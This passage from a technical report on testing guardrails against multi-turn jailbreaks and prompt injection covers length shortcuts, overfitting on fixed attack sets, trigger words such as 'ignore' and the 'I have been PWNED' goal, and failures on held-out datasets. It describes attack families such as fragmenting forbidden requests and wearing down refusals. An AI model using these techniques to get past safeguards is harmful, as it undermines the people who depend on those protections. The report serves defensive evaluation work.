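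The false alarms are about as common as one would expect under the any-turn rule. In a separate test on single prompts, the five-classifier version wrongly flagged 30.7% of benign prompts. If flags were independent, that rate would lead to 89% of six-turn benign conversations being flagged. The comparison is only rough, because the single-prompt test deliberately included harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks.

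For every guardrail tested both ways, scoring each turn separately instead of the whole text raised the false-positive rate by at least as many percentage points as it improved detection. For OpenAI's service, both rates rose by 17.7 points. With all nine BAGEL classifiers, turn-by-turn scoring caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms, so this is the only pair in the table that shows which mode is better. In the other pairs, turn-by-turn scoring caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

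Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks and SafeMTData are collections of attacks, so most of the benign conversations probably come from the third dataset. If so, some of the difference between the two columns may reflect how the datasets differ in style or length rather than in hostility.

### Attacks assembled from suspicious phrases

Corll's filter, which adds up phrase matches over a conversation, did far better in its own test. It caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign ones (1.2%). The attacks were unusually well suited to the filter, which makes the result less remarkable for a method that uses only pattern matching.

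Corll knew of no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections, so built one. Nine of the attacks are handwritten. The other 579 are conversations assembled from sentences in WildJailbreak, a large collection of single prompts. Corll selected sentences that fit the filter's categories of suspicious phrase, such as claims that an administrator has approved the request, so the attacks contain the kind of wording the filter was designed to match. The test shows fairly well whether the formula combines such matches sensibly, but provides little evidence of how often real attackers would use such phrases.

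The 90.8% also depends on the mix of attacks. The counts in this table follow from Corll's description of the 54 misses.

| How the attack was built | Attacks | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases from several categories | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Benign opening, then escalating phrases | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Phrases from one category | 179 | 140 | 78% |
| Handwritten | 9 | 9 | 100% |

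More than half of the attacks combine several categories, and the formula gives these attacks a higher score. A test of only single-category attacks would have given a rate of 78%.

Another choice is how to label 60 conversations in which one suspicious sentence appears among three or four harmless turns. Corll labelled them benign, to check that the filter tolerates an isolated phrase, and the filter flagged none of them. A different researcher might reasonably label them attacks abandoned early, and the same flags would then give a detection rate of 534 out of 648, or 82.4%.

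The rest of the benign set is more realistic than most because it includes 10,000 real ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection, each with at least three user turns and none marked as toxic. All 121 false alarms came from these conversations, typically from role-play, fiction or discussion of what AI systems can do. Excluding conversations with toxic turns probably lowered the false-positive rate, because it removed some of the innocent conversations most likely to contain alarming language.

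Corll also ran the filter on SafeMTData and Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, and it caught none of the attacks in either. Corll discloses this but excludes both datasets from the headline figure, arguing that their attacks use innocuous language that no phrase matcher could detect. Excluding them is defensible for a filter described as a detector of injection phrases, but a buyer who wants protection against multi-turn attacks in general would need the zeros in the average. If the test had included another 588 attacks with such innocuous language, the detection rate would have been 45%. SafeMTData is also one of the three sources of the BAGEL test, so the two studies disagree about which attacks a multi-turn guardrail should catch.

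### Conversation length as a shortcut

If the attacks in a test set are longer than the benign conversations, a guardrail can score well without recognising attacks. Suppose a guardrail flags 5% of turns at random. Under the any-turn rule, it would flag 64% of 20-turn attacks but only 5% of one-turn benign conversations.

CoSafe, a public dataset of multi-turn attacks, has an extreme form of this problem. Mishra and colleagues used 1,800 of its conversations, 750 that escalate gradually towards a harmful request and 1,050 that serve as the negative class. The escalating conversations all have three user turns and the negatives all have one, so counting turns separates the two classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Their simplest guardrail score, a weighted sum of three signals, reached 0.9999.

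To remove the effect of length, they kept the 750 escalating conversations and replaced the negatives with 132 benign three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users have shared. The AUROC of the weighted sum fell to 0.083, far below chance. One of the three signals measures how far a conversation moves from its opening topic, and ordinary users changed the subject more than these attackers did. The threshold chosen on CoSafe also flagged all 120 benign ShareGPT chats in a separate test.

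Another problem with CoSafe's negative class is that many of its one-turn cases are direct attacks rather than benign requests. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the full text of each conversation, and its AUROC was only 0.659. At the threshold that caught 90% of the escalating conversations, it also flagged 91.3% of the one-turn cases. Many of those flags may have been correct, but they count as false positives, so a judge that recognises direct attacks scores worse on this dataset than a method that only counts turns.

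Length can also work in the opposite direction. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) had a language model carry out 7,525 gradually escalating attacks, each limited to eight turns, on four target models, including another copy of itself. A language model judged 69.6% of the attacks successful. The researchers represented each message as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so that each conversation traced a path. Simple classifiers trained on features of the path, such as its length and how often it changed direction, distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991.

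Nearly all of this came from the number of turns. Failed attacks continued to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count from the data made no difference, because path length grows with every turn and gives the same information. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that lasted that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

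They estimate the contribution of length with a standard formula from signal detection theory. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where *d*′ is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 3.35, and 0.700 to about 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up. The squares are about 11.2 for the full data and 0.55 for shape alone, so length accounts for about 95% of the total.

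The drop in AUROC is clear enough, but that percentage is only approximate. It assumes normal distributions, independence and comparable sets of conversations, although the six-turn set leaves out every quick success and only 21.9% of its attacks succeeded.

Neither AUROC measures a guardrail's detection rate, because every conversation in the study was an attack and the task was to predict which attacks would succeed. Without benign conversations, the data can't give a false-positive rate either. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model the study used for comparison, had an AUROC of 0.49 when it saw only the first four turns. Ozmen and Majumdar take this as evidence that filters based on content fail early in a conversation. But a guardrail that correctly gave every one of these attacks the same high score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

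### Equal lengths and a reversed ranking

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench so that a guardrail could not identify attacks by conversation length. Every conversation in its first version has eight user turns, and the 600 attacks and 600 benign conversations cover the same topics. The attacks belong to three families. In fragmentation, the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. In conditioning, the user gradually wears down the model's refusals. In aggregation, the user collects individually harmless facts that together reveal something sensitive. A program generated the conversations from templates that also determine the labels, so no person had to label them.

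The three signals in the weighted sum are drift from the opening topic, the amount of sensitive information disclosed about named people and places, and any decline in refusals. Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes these signals and a few other features turn by turn. They trained it on 720 conversations, used 240 to set a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, and tested it on the remaining 240. They set the thresholds for the other scoring methods the same way.

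| Scoring method | AUROC | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest drift score of any turn | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Simple network using each feature's maximum | 0.787 | 60.8% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| CRA-Net without the disclosure and refusal signals | 1.000 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full text | 1.000 | 0% |

The fifth row shows that a guardrail can have a perfect AUROC and a false-positive rate of 100% at the threshold in use. This version of CRA-Net ranked every attack above every benign conversation, but all its scores fell in a narrow band near 1. The threshold from the validation data was below that band, so the guardrail flagged every conversation.

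The weighted sum has an overall AUROC of 0.598, which seems barely better than chance, but its results within each family are extreme. The table gives the AUROC in each family for the sum and for versions of it with one signal removed.

| Scoring method | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| Highest drift score of any turn | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
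| Weighted sum without drift | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Weighted sum without disclosure | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| CRA-Net | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The weighted sum separates attacks from benign conversations almost perfectly in two families, but in the third, aggregation, it gives most benign conversations higher scores than the attacks. The overall score of 0.598 is lower than the average of the three family scores (0.715) because it also compares attacks from one family with benign conversations from another.

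Mishra and colleagues attribute the reversal to the subjects of the conversations. The benign aggregation conversations are about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and contain many names and places that the software recognises. The attacks are about invented people and contain fewer of these, so the disclosure signal rises more in the benign conversations.

The published figures suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Removing the disclosure signal lowers the AUROC on aggregation from 0.159 to zero, while removing drift raises it to 0.678. Drift alone ranks the family completely backwards, so it seems to be the main cause. The choice of subjects could still be responsible if a conversation about Marie Curie's life moves further from its opening than one about an invented person, but the published results don't show whether it does.

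An AUROC of zero is suspicious. It means that the score separates the two classes perfectly but in the wrong direction, so reversing its sign would give a perfect detector. Real attacks and real innocent questions are unlikely to differ so neatly on one crude measure. It is more plausible that the templates contain an accidental clue. The benchmark's 9,600 user turns contain only 1,197 different messages, so many test messages also appear in the training data.

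CRA-Net could learn such clues during training, so its 0.993 is hard to interpret. When Mishra and colleagues trained it without aggregation conversations, it also ranked that family completely backwards. GPT-4o-mini had no training on the benchmark, so its perfect score is better evidence that the text itself reveals the attacks. But it judged each conversation only once, after the end, so its score doesn't show whether it could have detected the attacks in time.

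Equal length removes one shortcut, but a tester still has to look for others. The tester can quickly check how well a few naive scores, such as the number of turns, words or names, separate the classes. If one of them does nearly as well as the guardrail, or gets an AUROC near zero, the test set probably needs fixing. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths, so that readers can see how much length contributes.

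### What a stored attacker cannot do

In a replay, the attacker's messages stay the same whatever the guardrail does. Suppose a guardrail that blocks flagged messages flags the third turn of a recorded eight-turn attack. A real attacker would probably have rephrased the message, opened a new chat or given up. The replay sends the fourth turn as recorded, so the remaining turns belong to a conversation that would not have taken place. The replay still shows which turn is flagged first, but flags on later turns are much weaker evidence of how the guardrail would perform in use.

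The model's replies are also fixed. They came from whatever model took part in the original conversation, and a different model might have refused earlier or given the attacker less useful information. A guardrail that scores the whole history therefore scores replies that the protected model might never have written.

Recordings can also leave out failed attempts. In the attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar generated, the attacking model could respond to a refusal by withdrawing its last message and trying a different one, up to twice per attack. The stored conversation omits the withdrawn messages, which may well have been among the most obviously hostile, since they had just drawn a refusal. A guardrail running during the original attack could have flagged them, but one tested on the replay cannot, so replay may underestimate a guardrail. It may also overestimate one, because the stored attacker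 cannot learn what the guardrail blocks.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to reason about the course of a conversation before answering. They tested it live against seven automated multi-turn attack methods, using 120 harmful goals kept out of training. On average, 14.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 74.9% against the original model. These are attack success rates for a model that defends itself, so they can't be compared with the detection rate of a separate filter on stored conversations.

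## How tuning on a fixed attack set inflates the score

After a replay, developers use the score and the list of missed attacks to improve the guardrail, then replay the same attacks to see whether the change helped. A fixed attack set is a collection of attacks that stays the same from one test to the next. Once its results have influenced the guardrail, the score partly reflects how closely the developers have fitted the guardrail to those particular attacks. This is overfitting, and it can add a fraction of a percentage point to the score or account for a whole improvement, depending on what the developers saw and what they did with it.

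### Test attacks in the training data

The most direct route is to train the guardrail on attacks that later appear in the test. Suppose a share *c* of the test attacks were in the training data and the guardrail catches all of those, while it catches the others at rate *r*. Then:

measured detection rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

If *r* is 60% and *c* is 40%, the measured rate is 76%. A buyer can't correct for the inflation without knowing *c*, and developers often don't disclose enough to calculate it. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that almost all the existing prompt-injection detectors it examined came without their training data, even when the models were public.

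Training and test data can also overlap by accident, because public collections borrow from each other. HiddenLayer, a security company that develops its own injection detector, reviewed a number of these collections. One has 535,000 rows and merges several others. Another of the same size repackages HackAPrompt, a large set of prompts from a hacking contest. A developer who trains on the repackaged version and tests on the original is testing on the training data.

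Removing duplicates solves only part of the problem. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* and removed duplicates within and between collections. The best of the small classifiers they trained caught 96.3% of the held-out attacks from these collections, while Llama Guard 2 caught 73.3% of the same attacks. But the small classifier had trained on other prompts from the same collections, and prompts in a collection often share a template or style, so some of its lead probably comes from having seen similar prompts.

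One of the 15 defences, from a toolkit called LangKit, compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, so it would catch any test attack already in the store. Zizzo and colleagues note that the store's contents are not specified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the defence's score comes from such matches.

### A rule for every miss

Developers can also fit a guardrail to the test by hand. Suppose it catches 160 of 200 attacks, and for each of the 40 misses the developers write a rule that looks for a distinctive phrase from that attack. When they replay the same 200 attacks, the guardrail scores 100%. If each phrase occurs only in the attack it came from, the detection rate on new attacks is still 80%. If the rules catch a quarter of the new attacks that the guardrail would otherwise have missed, the rate rises to 85%. The replay score is 100% in both cases, so the developers can't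 use it to judge whether the rules help against new attacks.

Tuning can remove false alarms from a test in the same way. Corll's phrase-matching filter wrongly flagged 121 benign conversations, and Corll argues that more specific phrases would solve the problem. Narrowing the phrases until none of those conversations matched would reduce the false-positive rate on that corpus to zero, but it wouldn't show how much the change would help with other conversations. Narrower phrases might also miss more attacks.

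A perfect score can be a warning sign when some labels are wrong. If 10 of the 200 "attacks" are harmless, an ideal guardrail would flag the other 190 and score 95%. A guardrail that scores 100% must also be flagging those 10 harmless prompts, perhaps because someone wrote rules to catch them.

### Keeping the best of many versions

Developers who never read the missed attacks can still inflate the score by trying many versions and keeping the best. Suppose every version has a true detection rate of 80% and the test has 200 attacks. The standard error of one measured rate is:

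√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

If the scores of 20 such versions vary independently, the best will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 5.3 points, above the true rate. The developers would then report about 85% for a guardrail that catches 80%. The table gives the expected best score for other cases, using the normal approximation.

| Attacks in the test | 1 version | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
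|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| 5,000 | 80.0% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% |

Selection of this kind inflates the score much less than patching every miss, which takes the same guardrail to 100%. The inflation from selection also shrinks as the test grows, while enough patches will bring the score to 100% on a test of any size. The table probably overstates the effect of selection, because successive versions of a guardrail tend to catch the same attacks. If the scores of the 20 versions have a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), which reduces it from 5.3 points to 1.7.

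### Thresholds, and a jump of 12 points

Using the test set only to choose a threshold usually does limited harm, provided that new prompts resemble the old ones. Suppose developers set the threshold just above the highest score among 250 benign test prompts, which gives a measured false-positive rate of zero. A new benign prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 251, so it has a 1 in 251 chance of scoring highest. It could be flagged only if it does, so the true false-positive rate should be no more than about 0.4%.

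A parameter can affect the detection rate much more if many test attacks have the same structure. Corll tried 21 values from 0.15 to 0.65 for *ρ*, the weight of persistence in the filter's formula. Raising *ρ* from 0.375 to 0.400 increased the detection rate from 77.4% to 89.8%, which is about 73 more attacks detected, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%.

Two of the filter's phrase categories, false claims of authority and probing for ways around a restriction, each have a weight of 0.3. An attack that matches only one of them, on every turn, reaches the blocking threshold of 0.7 once *ρ* is 0.4, so all such attacks crossed the threshold at the same value of *ρ*.

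Real attackers are unlikely to be so uniform. At Corll's chosen setting of 0.45, an attack that uses only one of these categories must match on at least 89% of its turns to reach 0.7. Some of the test attacks apparently fell short of this, since Corll attributes 39 of the filter's 54 misses to these low-weight categories, and the filter would have caught a conversation that matched on every turn.

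The sweep used the same conversations as the headline result, but picking the best setting probably raised the score only slightly. Raising *ρ* can only add flags, so the 21 versions are far from independent. Corll also doesn't seem to have picked the highest score. Corll says that F1 peaks at 85.9% when *ρ* is 0.45, but the published rates for 0.6 (95.9% detection and 1.51% false positives) imply an F1 of about 86.5%.

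The way Corll assembled the attacks is the more serious problem. Tuning on separate validation data would prevent the selection effect, but if the validation attacks came from the same phrases and recipe, the same class would cross the threshold there too. A good validation score would then show only that the setting suits the recipe.

### Trigger words

A guardrail can also learn an unintended shortcut from its training data. Many prompt injections tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a detector can do well on a typical attack set by flagging the word "ignore". The false positives this causes won't show up in testing if the benign prompts rarely contain that word.

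Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to reveal this. They ranked words by frequency, separately for attacks and benign prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words with no special connection to attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

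Four open-source detectors available in 2024 each classified fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly, so they must have flagged more than 40% of them, since all are benign. Li and Liu describe this accuracy as close to random guessing, which would score 50%. A filter that never flagged anything would score 100%, so NotInject is useful only alongside a test of detection. Two other guardrails, LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3, did well on NotInject but were weaker at catching attacks. Because the sentences contain trigger words by design, the results don't give a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

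Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, to avoid the shortcut. They fed it each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and added the sentences to the training data. They left NotInject out of the training data to keep the test fair. InjecGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across benign prompts, attacks and NotInject.

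The training and test sentences are not fully separate, because the same language model wrote both from the same kind of prompt, using one, two or three of the chosen words each time. InjecGuard was therefore trained on sentences very similar to those in the test, and some of its improvement may not extend to harmless sentences that people write.

### What the public attack sets contain

Vocabulary alone is enough to recognise many of the attacks in public collections. Zizzo and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple kind of classifier, using only individual words and punctuation marks as input. On held-back prompts from its training collections, it caught 61.8% of attacks, and 99.5% of its flags were correct. It had a higher F1 than nine of the 11 defences the researchers hadn't trained themselves, but it did much worse on collections it had not seen.

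Zizzo and colleagues found that their other small classifiers remained competitive with far larger guardrails even on the unseen collections. They offer two explanations. The public data may already cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough for a small classifier to suffice. Or large guardrails may handle unfamiliar attacks better, but the public sets are too narrow to show it. The results don't show which explanation is right, and a developer who tunes on these sets is effectively assuming the first.

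HiddenLayer favours the second explanation in its review, arguing that the sets go out of date as developers train on them, which inflates detection rates, and that many contain old attacks that current models resist. Some sets also label a prompt as an attack because it asks for toxic or politically biased text, even if the prompt uses no attack technique. One widely available set of 662 prompts consists mainly of attempts to get politically biased answers.

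HiddenLayer's review is especially critical of HackAPrompt, which has 602,000 rows and no labels. Many of its prompts try to make the model print "I have been PWNED". HiddenLayer warns that a developer who tunes on it may end up with a detector for that phrase. As a check, the company sent samples from several sets to three language models. The models refused HackAPrompt prompts much less often than prompts from two sets that the company rated more highly. Refusals are weak evidence, though. As HiddenLayer acknowledges, a model may also fail to refuse because an attack has worked. HiddenLayer also sells testing services, so it has an interest in finding free test sets inadequate.

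### How much reuse a test set can stand

There is a mathematical theory of how quickly a test set wears out. If developers fix *k* versions before seeing any results, and the test has *n* attacks drawn at random, the chance that at least one measured rate is wrong by more than *ε* is at most:

2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 2,000 attacks, one version's measured rate is within 3.0 points of its true rate with 95% confidence. If developers test 20 versions, all 20 measured rates are within 4.1 points of their true rates with the same confidence. Testing more versions therefore widens the margin of error only slightly, as long as the developers choose the versions in advance.

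The formula no longer applies once one result influences the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test cases but about 50% on fresh data. A developer who keeps only the phrases that seem to work on the test attacks does much the same thing.

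Dwork and colleagues also show how the damage depends on the amount of information developers receive. Each possible history of results could lead them to build a different next version. The chance of a badly wrong score is therefore at most the number of possible histories times the chance for one fixed version.

For a guardrail version chosen without using results from the 2,000 test attacks, the chance that the measured rate is wrong by more than 10 points is at most 2 × exp(−40), or about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. If developers have used earlier scores to tune the guardrail, this bound must be multiplied by the number of score sequences they could have seen. An exact score can take 2,001 values, so four earlier scores allow 2,001⁴ sequences and raise the bound to about 0.01%. After five scores it is 27%, and after six it guarantees nothing. A list of which attacks the guardrail missed can take 2²⁰⁰⁰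 values, so a single list removes the guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and ordinary developers will usually distort the score much less, but the limits show why reading the misses is much riskier than seeing a score.

Both of the best-known remedies restrict what the developer learns about the test data. Thresholdout, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, compares a result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. In the simulation above, it prevented the false result of 63%.

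*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Under this rule, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with √*k*. Going from 20 submissions to 2,000 can therefore multiply the error by ten on an ordinary leaderboard, but multiplies the worst-case error under the Ladder rule by about 1.4.

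Small tests remain a problem. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, a 2016 reply to Blum and Hardt, reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the sample is small. Many attack sets have only a few hundred cases. The ARC Prize reasoning benchmark has a private set of 100 tasks. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on that set by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

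### Less overfitting than expected

In ordinary machine learning, reusing test sets seems to have done far less harm than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been testing on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

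If the drop came from overfitting through years of tuning, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best model and from 85.6% to 73.1% for a much older approach. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

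Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled images, varying only how often human labellers had to agree that an image showed the object. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions. They can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, because that would not change the models' ranking.

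*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) reached a similar conclusion from 120 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, but their scores on a hidden part decide the final ranking. The two scores usually agreed closely, and even among the best submissions they typically differed by less than one point of accuracy.

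*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception from a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants. One team tuned its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) says more broadly that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard. But some of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps, so they don't contradict the finding that large gaps are unusual.

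### Whether guardrails are a different case

These results probably carry over to a team that trains several ordinary classifiers, compares their total scores on a few thousand attacks held back at random, and never looks at the individual misses. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the last are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods produce rather similar models, so there are fewer chances to find one that happens to suit the test.

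Patching misses by hand removes both protections, because the developers see each missed attack instead of only a total score, and a list of rules can fit any set of prompts. Kaggle competitors get the test cases without the answers, so they can't simply write a rule for each mistake.

The size of the test set also matters. Two of the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues found had very little independent test data. One had a public test set of 90 cases, and the other had about 4,000 cases from seven people. Many attack sets resemble the second, with hundreds or thousands of prompts but only a few templates or authors. Counting each prompt as independent then makes the standard error too small. If 200 attacks are close copies of 20 originals, and the guardrail treats all copies of an original alike, the standard error is 8.9 points instead of 2.8.

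The largest difference is that both studies of reuse measured performance on new cases from nearly the same source as the old ones, and nobody chose the photographs because the classifiers got them wrong. An attacker who can see what the guardrail blocks will choose attacks that it misses. A developer could therefore avoid overfitting, accurately measure a detection rate of 80% on a random sample of known attacks, and still catch a much smaller share of the attacks that people send once the guardrail is in use.

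## Tests on attacks the guardrail has not seen

To estimate how well a guardrail will detect new attacks, testers need a held-out set of cases that the developers did not use to train the guardrail, write its rules or choose its threshold. The test is harder the more these cases differ from the ones the developers used. The table lists the usual designs, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Design | What the tester does | What training and test may still share |
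|---|---|---|
| Random split | Sets aside a random share of all prompts | Near-copies, templates, the style of each source |
| Grouped split | Keeps all near-copies of a prompt on the same side | The style of each source |
| Leave one dataset out | Trains on every collection but one and tests on that one | Attack types that several collections contain |
| Leave one family out | Removes every example of one attack type from training | General signs of hostility |
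| Newly written attacks | Writes prompts that no public collection contains | Techniques borrowed from older attacks |
| Time split | Trains on prompts up to a date and tests on later ones | Old attacks that people still use |

Suppose a collection has 1,000 attacks built from 20 templates, 50 from each. If a tester sets aside 200 attacks at random, the test set will have about 10 from each template and the training set about 40, so the test set will contain no new templates. A grouped split would put all 50 attacks from a template in the same set.

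Repeated wording can greatly affect test scores. Mishra and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the templates in CRA-Bench, which raised the number of different user messages from 1,197 to 3,359. They then retrained and retested their detectors. CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, while CRA-Net DA, a variant trained to ignore differences between attack families, scored 0.919. This test was still less strict than a grouped split, because training and test conversations drew on the same pool of paraphrases.

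A time split is sometimes an easier test for the guardrail than leaving out a family, because attackers keep using old prompts. But it matches the developer's real situation, with past attacks to learn from and future ones to catch. Malware researchers argued for it in *TESSERACT* (2019), and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) applies it to jailbreaks, using ten months of time-stamped prompts. One of its detectors uses human labels for the first month only and then keeps retraining on its own verdicts. It performed as well as a detector trained on human labels for all the data. This is encouraging, but the detector was updated throughout, so an operator who never updates a guardrail shouldn't expect the same result.

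### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security vendor Zenity, measured how much a standard split overstates performance. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. Fomin merged two password datasets because they were so alike, which left 17 datasets for the test.

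The guardrail was a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt. Fomin trained 17 probes, each on 16 of the 17 datasets, and tested each probe on the dataset left out of its training. Fomin compared the results with those from ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test data.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. This gap of 8.4 points means that the share of attack–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The gap was about the same for Gemma-3-27B (8.0 points) and larger for two small Qwen models (15.4 and 16.5).

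Some of the gap may come from pooling. The 0.912 comes from comparing attacks scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, some attacks will score below benign prompts even when each probe works well on its own dataset. Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between probes, so this probably happened to some extent.

Measuring accuracy on one dataset at a time avoids the comparison between probes. Six of the datasets have an official test portion, so Fomin could test on each portion with and without the rest of that dataset in the training data.

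| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron is a collection of ordinary business emails, so accuracy on it is one minus the false-positive rate. Leaving it out of training raised the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 17.4%. Unseen benign text can be as much of a problem for an operator as unseen attacks, though tests on unseen attacks get most of the attention.

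Part of the gap may arise because six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a probe can predict the label in those datasets by recognising the source. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts.

Results for the left-out datasets also varied widely. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, which hide instructions in tool responses, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. A high detection rate on one unseen dataset is therefore weak evidence of a high rate on another.

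### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for the cause, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A probe gives every feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset *i* in turn and computed the feature's retention:

*r*ⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of (weight of *j* without dataset *i*) / *w*ⱼ

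If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 3%. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below about one half. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama, and 44% were for Gemma. The Llama share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on attacks than on benign prompts, so a developer who checked only for that difference would have thought them sound.

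Fomin does not claim that these features explain the gap. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. A feature that correctly detects a certain kind of attack can also have low retention, because it will lose its weight when the only dataset containing that kind is left out.

Fomin got better evidence by training a second classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, so a guardrail could easily learn to recognise sources. Seven standard techniques meant to reduce dependence on the source changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so the problem seems hard to fix in training, at least with simple probes.

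### Deployed guardrails on the same prompts

Fomin also ran the prompts through two guardrails from Meta, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, and through Llama-3.1-8B with an instruction to judge each prompt. The table gives detection rates by type of attack, with the probe set to a strict threshold of 0.9.

| Attack type | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Probe, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
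| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in external text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in tool responses | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

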